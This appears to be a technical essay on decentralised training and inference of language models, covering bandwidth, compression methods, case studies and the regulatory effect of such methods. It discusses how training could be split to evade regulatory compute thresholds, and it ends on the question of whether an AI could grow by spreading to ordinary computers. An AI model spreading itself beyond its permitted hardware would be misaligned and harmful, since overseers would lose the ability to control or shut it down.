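Training at a single site is more reliable. OpenAI reports that one network failure could often crash or stall a whole training job, and long cables between sites add more parts that can fail. These cables also run under roads that the company doesn't control.

Splitting a run also complicates the software, and the company needs permits in several places, both for the buildings and for the fibre between them. The greatest advantage of one campus may be flexibility, because it can use any method that works across separate sites as well as methods that don't. If the next important advance needs heavy traffic between all the GPUs, a company that has spread them over 23 sites can't easily use it.

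The main reason to split training across sites is electricity. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued that limits on power, permits and construction were pushing single-site training to breaking point. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and even the country's largest transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

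Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can power, and to spread a training run over several only when they have no better option. It thinks that will happen above 10 gigawatts, with each site supplying between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Crusoe says its planned campus in Wyoming, which starts at 1.8 gigawatts, could reach 10 gigawatts on a single site.

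## Training over ordinary internet links

Companies that train across distant sites can lay or rent enough fibre to exchange a full gradient at every step. People who pool their computers over the public internet can't. In Epoch AI's 5,000-year example, sending the gradient of a 671-billion-parameter model over a home connection and passing the result back takes

$$\frac{2\times 671\times10^{9}\times 32\ \text{bits}}{60\times10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 8.3\ \text{days}$$

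Over the run's 235,000 steps, that adds up to about 5,300 years. On the same assumptions, an exchange takes under ten minutes only if the model has fewer than about 600 million parameters.

Developers would have to cut the traffic about 20,000-fold to fit the exchanges into a 100-day run. No single method does that, but they can combine several, and the savings multiply.

### Exchanging less often

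The most widely used method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets nodes train alone for long stretches:

1. All R nodes start a round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each node trains its own copy on its own data for H ordinary steps, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
3. Each node r subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, θ − θ_r, is its pseudo-gradient.
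4. The nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. Every node applies the average to the old parameters. This is the outer step, and it gives all the nodes the same model again.

In its simplest form, the outer step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\theta-\theta_r\right)$$

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the nodes' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each outer step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

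The nodes exchange data once every H steps instead of after every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Douillard and colleagues raised H to 500 with only a small loss of quality. Some quality is lost because the nodes' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging the copies doesn't fully correct for this.

The penalty also grows with the number of nodes. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need six times the computation of a single site to reach the same quality. This figure is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates very far from eight nodes. A node can also be a whole cluster, so by the same rule, 10,000 GPUs at 20 sites would need only about 1.8 times the computation of a single site.

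### Sending less in each exchange

Nodes can also use fewer bits for each number they send. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits per number instead of 32, which cut traffic fourfold. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, sends 4, which cuts it eightfold. Some researchers have tried a single bit, but nobody has yet shown that this works at scale.

A more drastic step is to leave out most of the numbers. In top-k sparsification, a node sends only its k largest changes. Discarding the rest would lose many small changes that add up over time, so nodes save them for later, a technique known as error feedback. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the version they used to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. If Δ is a node's pseudo-gradient and e is its store of unsent changes, then

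$$\text{sent} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e+\Delta)\big),\qquad e_{\text{new}} = \beta e+\Delta-\text{sent}$$

Q rounds the numbers to a few bits, and β makes old unsent changes fade. At the chosen β of 0.95, a small change that recurs every round can build up to 20 times its original size, which makes it much more likely to be sent.

Lidin and colleagues divide the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and send 64 numbers from each block. Each number takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. The block's full gradient would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. Most of the data sent is positions, which a tighter code could shorten to about 7.4 bits each, but the encoding took too much extra work. The nodes also exchange only once every 30 steps, so they send about 4,400 times less than if they sent the full gradient at every step.

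Both kinds of compression make the exchanged gradients less accurate. Epoch AI judges the loss modest in practice, and Lidin and colleagues report that their optimiser, SparseLoCo, does better than uncompressed DiLoCo. It is less clear how well such methods work with many nodes. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each node sends a small selection of its parameters to a few peers picked at random each round. With 16 nodes, each sends a fifteenth of what an ordinary all-reduce would require. Because the messages are so small, each node can contact more peers as the network grows, which limits the loss of quality. The main test was encouraging but not conclusive, because it used 32 nodes but a model with only 134 million parameters.

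In Streaming DiLoCo, nodes synchronise one part of the model at a time while they continue training, which hides much of the communication behind computation. With 4-bit numbers and infrequent exchanges, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI estimates that with streaming, INTELLECT-1 could have been about 2.7 times as large and still hidden its exchanges within its computing time. INTELLECT-1 spent 7 minutes on each exchange and 38 minutes computing between exchanges. If the computing time stayed the same, the model could be about five times as large, but developers would normally train a larger model on a larger cluster, which finishes its computing sooner. If the model is n times as large, the exchange takes n times as long, while the computing time shrinks by a factor of n^0.7. The two are equal when n^1.7 = 38/7, which gives n ≈ 2.7.

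The table applies the savings to the 5,300-year example:

| Method added | Traffic reduced by | Time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | – | 5,300 years |
| One exchange every 500 steps | 500 times | 11 years |
| 4 bits per number instead of 32 | 8 times | 16 months |
| Only a quarter of the numbers | 4 times | 4 months |

Streaming could hide part of the remaining four months. The table leaves out the data needed to send the positions of the numbers, and its figures depend on all three methods working together on a model this large, which nobody has tested. Even so, bandwidth alone no longer makes the example absurd, though memory still does, because every machine would have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

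### Splitting the model among small machines

Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that in data-parallel runs, the memory of the smallest machine allowed to join limits the size of the model. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but each participant needed eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, at a cost of about $50 an hour, and few people have that hardware.

Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only some of the layers. Data has to cross the network for every token, but *SWARM Parallelism*, a 2023 paper by Max Ryabinin and colleagues, points out that this becomes less of a bottleneck as models grow. If a layer is n numbers wide, a machine sends n numbers per token to the next machine but does a number of operations proportional to n², so doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic and only doubles the traffic. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, reports that methods of this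 kind trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit links at about half the normal speed.

A rough calculation shows how far home hardware still falls short for larger models. Suppose a model has 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages, and each stage passes on 4,096 numbers per token. In the forward pass, a stage does about 2.5 billion operations per token, which takes 49 microseconds on a GPU running at 50 trillion operations per second. Sending 4,096 16-bit numbers over a 200-megabit-per-second link takes 328 microseconds, so the link is nearly seven times too slow to keep up with the GPU.

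Protocol Models, a method from the company Pluralis Research, closes that gap. It restricts the numbers passed between stages to a small subspace, so the receiving stage can reconstruct them from a much shorter list. This cuts traffic by up to a factor of 100, which would reduce the time to send each token's data in the example to about 3 microseconds.

*Agora* reports the largest public test of this approach. Over 40 days in 2026, 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model came close to matching a centrally trained reference model, and the system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s would. In smaller experiments, training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines, but quality suffered when fewer than about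 85% of the machines took part in an exchange.

The pool of hardware was small, however. The run processed 170,000 tokens a second, at 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of capacity, which implies a total capacity of about 40,000 trillion operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 40 H100s. The Pluralis-8B run showed that hundreds of unreliable home computers can train a model together, but it did not show that they can supply a large amount of computing power.

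Other new methods apply to only part of training. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) split long texts among machines and compress the traffic between them by more than 95%. With this compression, models with around a billion parameters trained as quickly over 300-megabit links as they did without compression over links more than 300 times faster.

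Adapting a finished model needs even less communication. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that randomly drops 95% of the numbers passed between stages. A separate group of machines occasionally calculates gradients without dropping anything, and the system uses these to correct the noisy ones. Together with compressed gradient exchanges, this made training more than 40 times faster on links of about 200 megabits per second, without loss of quality. The method works because a finished model changes slowly, and the paper's analysis predicts no benefit when training from scratch.

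*SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) makes each message very small. A machine shifts the model's parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures which shift improves the results and by how much. It sends the other machines that measurement and the seed of its random-number generator, which they use to reconstruct the direction. Guessing directions is much less efficient than calculating gradients, and these runs took ten times as many steps as the ordinary methods they were compared with. The method also applies only to fine-tuning, and the tests used at most 128 machines and models of under 2 billion parameters.

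### Reinforcement learning with outdated copies

In reinforcement learning, most machines only download parameters and send back finished attempts, so they exchange no gradients. For a model with 32 billion parameters of 16 bits, each download is 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second. Asynchronous training lets the machines keep working during the download instead of waiting, using a copy that is typically two to five updates old.

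INTELLECT-2, from the company Prime Intellect, used this method in 2025 to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI says that more than 800 nodes generated attempts, and that generating them used four times as much computation as training. The difference arose partly because the system discarded groups in which every attempt scored the same, since the model can't learn from them.

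*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites an evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The paper cautions that the cause may be reinforcement learning methods generally rather than the scattered hardware. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster.

### How good the resulting models are

INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 nodes of eight H100s. Lidin and colleagues put its average exchange between nodes at 8.3 minutes, slightly longer than Epoch AI's figure, so communication took up about 18% of the time. Each node needs a link of roughly 300 megabits per second to sum 10 billion 8-bit numbers across 14 nodes in 8.3 minutes.

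Covenant-72B is seven times as large, yet the nodes training it spent only 5.5% of the time communicating. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. The system checked their work by measuring how much each submission improved the model on a small sample of text. If a submission improved the model more on random text than on the text its sender was assigned, the sender got a negative score.

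The reported link speeds are too low to fit the 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. One node's compressed message is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the messages of 19 other nodes would take another ten minutes. The limits would roughly fit the 70 seconds if they apply to each of a node's eight GPUs, or if they are really in megabytes. In either case, a node could download at about 4 gigabits per second, far more than most homes can. If the stated limits apply to a whole node, communication would have taken about 38% of the time.

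The next table compares evaluation results from Lidin and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a short text. The computation column gives estimates based on six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Trained over | Tokens, trillion | Computation, FLOP | MMLU, % | HellaSwag, % |
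|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 1.0 | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central cluster | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Central cluster | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central cluster | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

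Covenant-72B roughly matches K2, which was trained with slightly more computation. The two earlier internet models perform badly for their size, and Consilience, from Nous Research, does no better than guessing on MMLU. Training over the internet therefore doesn't have to ruin a model, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the models learned from different data. For example, Covenant-72B's last stage of training included instructions, code and mathematics. After fine-tuning for chat, it scored higher than K2 on harder mathematics problems (26% against 19%) but much lower on school-level word problems (64% against 79%).

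LLaMA-2 came out in 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned by 2026 standards.

### The largest run so far

Two other projects claim larger models. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B, with 100 billion parameters, the largest decentralised run ever announced. The run used 48 A100s in five US data centres and reached about 65% of the speed of central training, but the announcement is more about model size than amount of training. At a typical 40% of peak speed, 48 A100s would need about two and a half years to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

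0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, over links of one gigabit per second. But 0G describes its system, DiLoCoX, as a training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a model anyone can download. In March 2026 the company began retraining the model in public and promised to release the result.

Covenant-72B therefore used the most computation of any completed run with a published token count and test results. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B planned a model more than ten times as large. A plan reported on a cryptocurrency news site is weak evidence that such a run will happen.

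### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI compared training runs over the internet with frontier runs. The largest internet runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

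Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to last that long. It considers gathering enough computers a harder problem than bandwidth. In principle there are plenty, since the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of them. The difficulty is persuading their owners to contribute. For comparison, Epoch AI looks at two projects that did assemble hardware from many owners:

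- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 100 days that would amount to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took.
- The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Neither comparison is exact. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating Folding@home's speed as a measure of AI training speed, because Folding@home's work is so different from AI training. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI at all, so that comparison is about how much money such a network can attract.

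Long, of Pluralis, makes the optimistic case from the same examples. He concedes that volunteers have never come close to a large company's capacity. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and in 2022 it drew about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. He argues that a training network could grow larger than any company's if it could pay people equally well. That is harder for a training network because a model earns nothing while it is still being trained, whereas Bitcoin miners earn money immediately. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution in which no participant ever holds the complete model. Users would then have to pay the network for access, and the network could share the income. Pluralis-8B used the equivalent of 40 H100s, which is still far below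 Bitcoin's scale.

From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that internet runs could grow to use 50 to 5,000 times as much computation, and that rapid growth could therefore last three to six years. But at a growth rate of 20-fold a year, they would reach those limits in only 1.3 to 2.8 years. The estimate of three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap to the frontier was closing. Correcting this makes Epoch AI's pessimism more convincing. A network as large as Bitcoin's would reach its limit of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2028, when frontier runs would be about 16 times larger and still growing.

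The evidence from 2026 also favours the pessimists. At 20-fold growth a year, the record should have risen roughly tenfold by October, to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given. Grok 4 still used about 1,000 times as much, and the largest run of autumn 2026 is projected to use about 6,000 times as much, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Records come irregularly, so one successful large run could restore the trend.

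The network behind Covenant-72B may also have been slower than Epoch AI estimated. The estimate was 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s of useful speed, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. But each node processed about 11.8 million tokens per 21-minute round, which for 16.9 nodes comes to only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. By that figure, the data centre is more than 4,000 times as fast.

Open projects can get more computing power from a single donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on GPU time donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as training Covenant-72B took.

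### Rules that rely on large sites

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that training a powerful model requires a large data centre, which governments can find and inspect. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that weaken this assumption: distributed training, in which one organisation runs several distant sites, and decentralised training, in which many parties contribute hardware and nobody is in charge.

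Distributed training is the easier of the two to monitor. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, however the work is divided, and that governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Building the sites and the fibre between them is also hard to hide, but this depends on heavy traffic between sites, which low-communication methods reduce and reinforcement learning may not need.

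Rules with a fixed compute threshold are easier to evade through distributed training than rules aimed at the frontier. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. About 290 nodes like Covenant-72B's could reach that threshold in 100 days, for about $35 million at $50 per node per hour. A developer could rent them from many cloud providers, each of which would see only a small part of the run. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Providers could look for regular exchanges between the parts, but they would have to share information to do so, and the developer could make the exchanges rarer or less regular. By Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo, 290 nodes need three times as much computation as a single site for the same result, so a model that crossed the threshold this way would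 be weaker than one that crossed it at a single site.

Controls on chips would still work, because low-communication training needs at least as much computation as ordinary training. Each node also needs fast memory and fast links between its GPUs, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls might cover these as well.

Stopping a decentralised run could be harder than detecting it. If participants come and go freely and each holds only part of the model, a regulator has nobody it can order to shut down the run or delete the model. Long and colleagues' method makes this more difficult, because it keeps scrambling the parts so that those collected at different times don't fit together. In their tests, repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the training tokens needed to train one from scratch.

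The internet runs completed so far had central points of control. Pluralis ran the services that admitted machines to its run and saved its progress. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged all their updates through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare, and never contacted each other directly.

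## Running one model on scattered machines

Machines that run a model together have to communicate for every token, because each token has to pass through all the layers before the model can start on the next. When machines train a model together, they can work for half an hour between exchanges.

### What travels for each token

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers and passes them through 61 layers. Suppose ten home computers each hold about six consecutive layers. Each computer runs its layers and sends the resulting 7,168 numbers to the next. The last computer chooses the next token and sends it back to the first.

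At two bytes per number, each message is about 14 kilobytes, which a home connection uploads in 1.9 milliseconds. If each hop also has a 50-millisecond delay, ten hops take 0.52 seconds. The chain can therefore generate at most 1.9 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast processors. Ten times the bandwidth would raise the limit only to 2.0.

Bandwidth matters more when the model processes a prompt, because the machines can send the data for all the prompt's tokens together. A 10,000-token prompt produces 143 megabytes of data at each hop, which takes 19 seconds to upload.

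Splitting the model within its layers, as in tensor parallelism, is far slower because it usually requires two exchanges per layer, or 122 per token. At 50 milliseconds each, the exchanges take 6.1 seconds per token if every computer sends directly to all the others. With the ring all-reduce used in training, ten computers would need 18 hops per exchange and almost two minutes per token.

Inside a data centre, however, splitting within layers is what makes a model fast, because many GPUs can read their parts of a layer at the same time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the time per token on N GPUs when memory is the limit:

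$$T = 2A\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right)+\frac{R}{N}$$

Adding GPUs shortens the time spent reading the model but lengthens the exchanges between them, so the best number of GPUs is (R/A)^(2/3). Here R is the time one GPU would need to read the whole model, and A is the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the delay per hop.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and Erdil counts four exchanges in each when the model runs on many GPUs. With a delay of one microsecond, A is 0.32 milliseconds. R would be about 41 milliseconds on one H100 if it had enough memory to hold the model. With these values, the model runs fastest on about 25 GPUs, at 4.2 milliseconds per token. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, A rises to 16 seconds, and adding a second GPU makes the model slower. The break-even delay is roughly 0.13 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel 26 kilometres through glass fibre.

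Even a single server loses a lot of speed to small delays. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* calculates that eight B200 GPUs have enough memory bandwidth to write 3,047 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In practice they are far slower, and SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to latency.

### Experts and stored context

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If each computer holds complete layers with all their experts, this design adds no network traffic. Splitting a layer's experts across computers, called expert parallelism, would again need two trips per layer, to the chosen experts and back, which would take about six seconds per token.

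A mixture-of-experts model makes network delay a larger share of the total time. At one byte per parameter, computers with a memory bandwidth of 1 TB/s would take 671 milliseconds to read every parameter but only 37 milliseconds to read the ones a token uses. The half second of network delay stays the same, so its share rises from 44% to 93%.

Each computer must also store its own layers' part of the key-value cache, the model's record of the text so far. This keeps messages small, because old tokens don't have to be sent again. But when a computer disconnects, its part of the cache is lost.

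Petals, a system for running large models on volunteers' computers, deals with this by also keeping copies of the messages on the user's machine. If a server drops out, the user's machine replays them to a replacement. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, tested this on a small model by making one message in 1,000 fail. For texts of 1,024 tokens, Petals generated 7.8 tokens per second, compared with 0.5 when restarting after each failure and 0.9 when recomputing the whole text for every token. The protection slows generation when nothing fails, with Petals reaching 10.7 tokens per second and the ordinary method 15.5.

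Caches have become much smaller since then. Borzunov and colleagues report a cache of 9.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens in a model the size of GPT-3, or about 4.7 megabytes per token. *GLM 5.2 on 4x GB10s*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a 744-billion-parameter model whose cache holds 500,000 tokens in 16 gigabytes, or 32 kilobytes per token.

### Many requests at once

If the ten-computer chain serves only one request, each computer is idle most of the time. Each could work on other requests while it waits. A home connection can upload about 520 of the 14-kilobyte messages per second, so the chain could in principle generate about 520 tokens per second in total. Because each token takes 0.52 seconds to go round the chain, reaching that rate would require about 270 requests in progress at once, and each request would still get only 1.9 tokens per second.

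At that speed, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering takes almost an hour and a half. Extra requests can't shorten this, since each token depends on the previous one. The delay matters less when the work can be split into hundreds of separate problems. Prime Intellect designed its software for such jobs, which include producing training data. In July 2025, the company announced the release of four million reasoning traces that contributors had generated together.

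The caches limit how many requests can be in progress at once. At 32 kilobytes per token, 270 requests of 10,000 tokens each need 86 gigabytes, or less than 9 gigabytes per computer. At 4.7 megabytes per token, the same requests would need nearly 13 terabytes.

Speculative decoding, also called drafting, can speed up a single request. A small model on the user's computer predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one that differs from its own output. One trip round the chain can then produce several tokens, but each message has to carry the numbers for every predicted token.

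Suppose the small model sends eight tokens for checking, and the large model ends up with three it can use. The table gives the time that one hop contributes to those three tokens over the home connection, ignoring computation:

| Requests travelling together | Without drafting | With drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 ms | 65 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 539 ms |

Drafting helps a single request because the delay is much longer than the sending time. With 32 requests in each message, the sending time is longer, and drafting makes the chain slower. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. With 32 requests, drafting worked best on a 45-gigabit network, but the paper's system switched it off at 500 megabits and below.

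### Petals and its successors

Borzunov and colleagues tested the effects of bandwidth and delay separately. They ran Llama 2 70B on three servers and got 2.29 tokens per second at one gigabit per second. Cutting the bandwidth to 100 megabits per second made no difference. Raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds cut the speed to 1.57 tokens per second. This added 200 milliseconds per token, which equals four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: from the user to the first server, twice between servers, and back to the user.

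They also ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 personal and university servers in Europe and North America, where it generated 0.83 tokens per second. The alternative for a user with one GPU was offloading, which keeps the parameters in the computer's ordinary memory and copies them to the GPU for each token. Offloading generated at most 0.18 tokens per second.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken this argument for Petals. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5 reads 21 gigabytes of parameters per token, and the same link to ordinary memory carries 31.5 gigabytes per second. A computer with enough ordinary memory for the whole model could copy those parameters in 0.67 seconds and write about 1.5 tokens per second without a network.

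Later systems try to use fewer hops and to hide the delay from those that remain. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), which builds on Petals, looks for the best way to place layers and route requests. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-32B on seven machines about 10 milliseconds apart and completed up to 3.6 times as many requests per second as an earlier system. They report an average latency of 37.6 milliseconds, but this is probably too short for even one token from this model on their hardware, so the unit may be seconds.

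Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA-30B on three machines and served 32 requests at once. Network communication took 57% of the time when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, compared with 18% in a data centre. On simulated 20-megabit links, their system, BloomBee, generated 67 tokens per second in total, or about two per second for each request. Splitting the batch in half helped a lot on these slow links, because the machines could process one half while sending the other. In a separate test, moving the caches to ordinary memory let the model fit on two GPUs instead of three, which raised throughput by 22% at 20 megabits because the data had one fewer network link to cross.

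The largest model in any of these internet tests belongs to leyten, in *Shard*, an open-source project. In June 2026, leyten ran GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on six workstation GPUs in different US states. A seventh GPU drafted tokens with a 9-billion-parameter model. The speed rose in steps:

| Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One token per trip | 1.87 |
| Drafting several tokens per trip | 1.99 |
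| Last GPU replies directly instead of passing results back along the chain | 2.94 |
| New guesses set out before earlier ones return | 16.6 |
| Faster software for the draft model | about 30 |

The first row, 0.53 seconds per token, is close to the worked example. Most of the improvement came from sending further guesses without waiting for the large model to check earlier ones. If an early guess is wrong, the later ones are wasted, so the method works best on predictable text and could be much slower on difficult reasoning.

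These figures are leyten's own, though the project publishes a log of each run that identifies the GPUs and records the measured delays. Shard can't yet connect through ordinary home routers without an open port. It also has an unsolved privacy problem, because a machine that runs some of the layers can recover part of the user's text from the numbers it processes.

For the smaller model gpt-oss-120B, leyten reports about 40 tokens per second on three scattered RTX 4090 gaming cards. Much of that speed came from moving the drafting machine closer to the other three, which cut a full trip from 174 to 102 milliseconds.

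Data centres are still much faster for one user. Baseten's *How we built the fastest GLM 5 API* reports more than 186 tokens per second. LMSYS (2026) reports 606 for another model, Ling-3.0-flash, on four GPUs, and cites Xiaomi's claim of 1,000 for a trillion-parameter model. But a scattered model no longer has to be as slow as the simple calculation implies. At 30 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take under six minutes, compared with about an hour and a half at 1.9.

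### The memory one complete copy needs

A machine needs enough memory for all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters, even though each token uses only a few of them. Leading open-weight models of 2026 have several hundred billion parameters or more. Many of these models run well with 4 bits per parameter, but practical 4-bit formats take up about an eighth more space because they also store scaling factors. The table includes this extra space but not the caches.

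| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 120 GB | 68 GB | One 96 GB workstation GPU |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 180 GB | Two 96 GB GPUs |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 744 GB | 419 GB | Server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 563 GB | Server with eight H100s (640 GB) |

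A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for more than 30 copies of the largest model in the table. The top version of Apple's 2025 Mac Studio, a desktop computer, has 512 gigabytes of memory and could hold GLM-5.2. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold a model of at most about 40 billion parameters.

Several small machines side by side can also run one model together. In *GLM 5.2 on 4x GB10s*, four linked desktop computers, each with 128 gigabytes of memory, generate about 20 tokens per second for one request and about 50 in total for eight. *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 + DFlash2 on 4× DGX Spark (TP4)* reports a peak of 69 tokens per second for a smaller model on similar hardware. Both results are users' own reports. Both setups split each layer across the machines, which works because the cables are short.

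### One stretched model or many copies

If every machine can hold the whole model, giving each its own copy is nearly always better than stretching one copy across them. Erdil's model leaves out chains of machines for this reason, except where memory is the limit. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose one machine has room for B requests and takes a time S to write a token for each. A chain of N machines has room for at least N times as many requests, but every token also crosses N hops with a delay of L. The chain's total output is higher than that of a single machine only if

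$$\frac{N B}{S+N L} > \frac{B}{S}$$

For a long chain, this means S must be greater than L. Prime Intellect says S is often less than 20 milliseconds and gives L as 100 milliseconds between continents. With those figures, a chain of ten machines would produce about a fifth as much text as one machine alone, while ten separate copies would produce ten times as much. This comparison somewhat understates the chain's potential output, because the chain stores the parameters only once and so has extra room for caches. But that room would have to increase the number of requests about fiftyfold for the chain to match the ten copies.

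Parallax uses the same approach when no single machine can hold a complete copy of the model. It builds as many chains of machines as it can, keeps each chain as short as possible, and avoids chains that span regions.

Separate copies also use hardly any network capacity. If they work together, they can exchange text, which takes about four bytes per token of English. The ten-computer chain sends more than 30,000 times as much data for every token it generates.

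In a data centre, the speed of each copy depends on how many users share it. In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), a service running GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs at first took nearly 40 milliseconds per token, or about 25 tokens per second for each user. That is slightly slower than leyten's scattered version, but the 24 GPUs were serving many requests at once, each with a 16,000-token prompt.

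Some groups might spread a model across machines even when complete copies would fit, to stop participants from taking it. Long and colleagues' method, which repeatedly scrambles the model's parts, also works when the network is running a finished model. Scrambling every 30 seconds added 3% to the time per token and 10% to GPU memory use, but the tests used models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

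Otherwise, the reason to stretch a model across machines is that it is too big for any one of them. Leyten's six workstation GPUs could hold either one stretched copy of GLM-5.2 or six complete copies of gpt-oss-120B. Which is more useful depends on how much better the larger model is at the task and whether six copies of the smaller one can divide the work.

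## Whether communication limits fast-growing distributed AI

The case against a fast-growing scattered AI runs as follows:

1. A mind needs dense, fast communication between its parts.
2. Networks outside data centres can't supply it.
3. An AI therefore couldn't grow quickly by spreading to ordinary computers.

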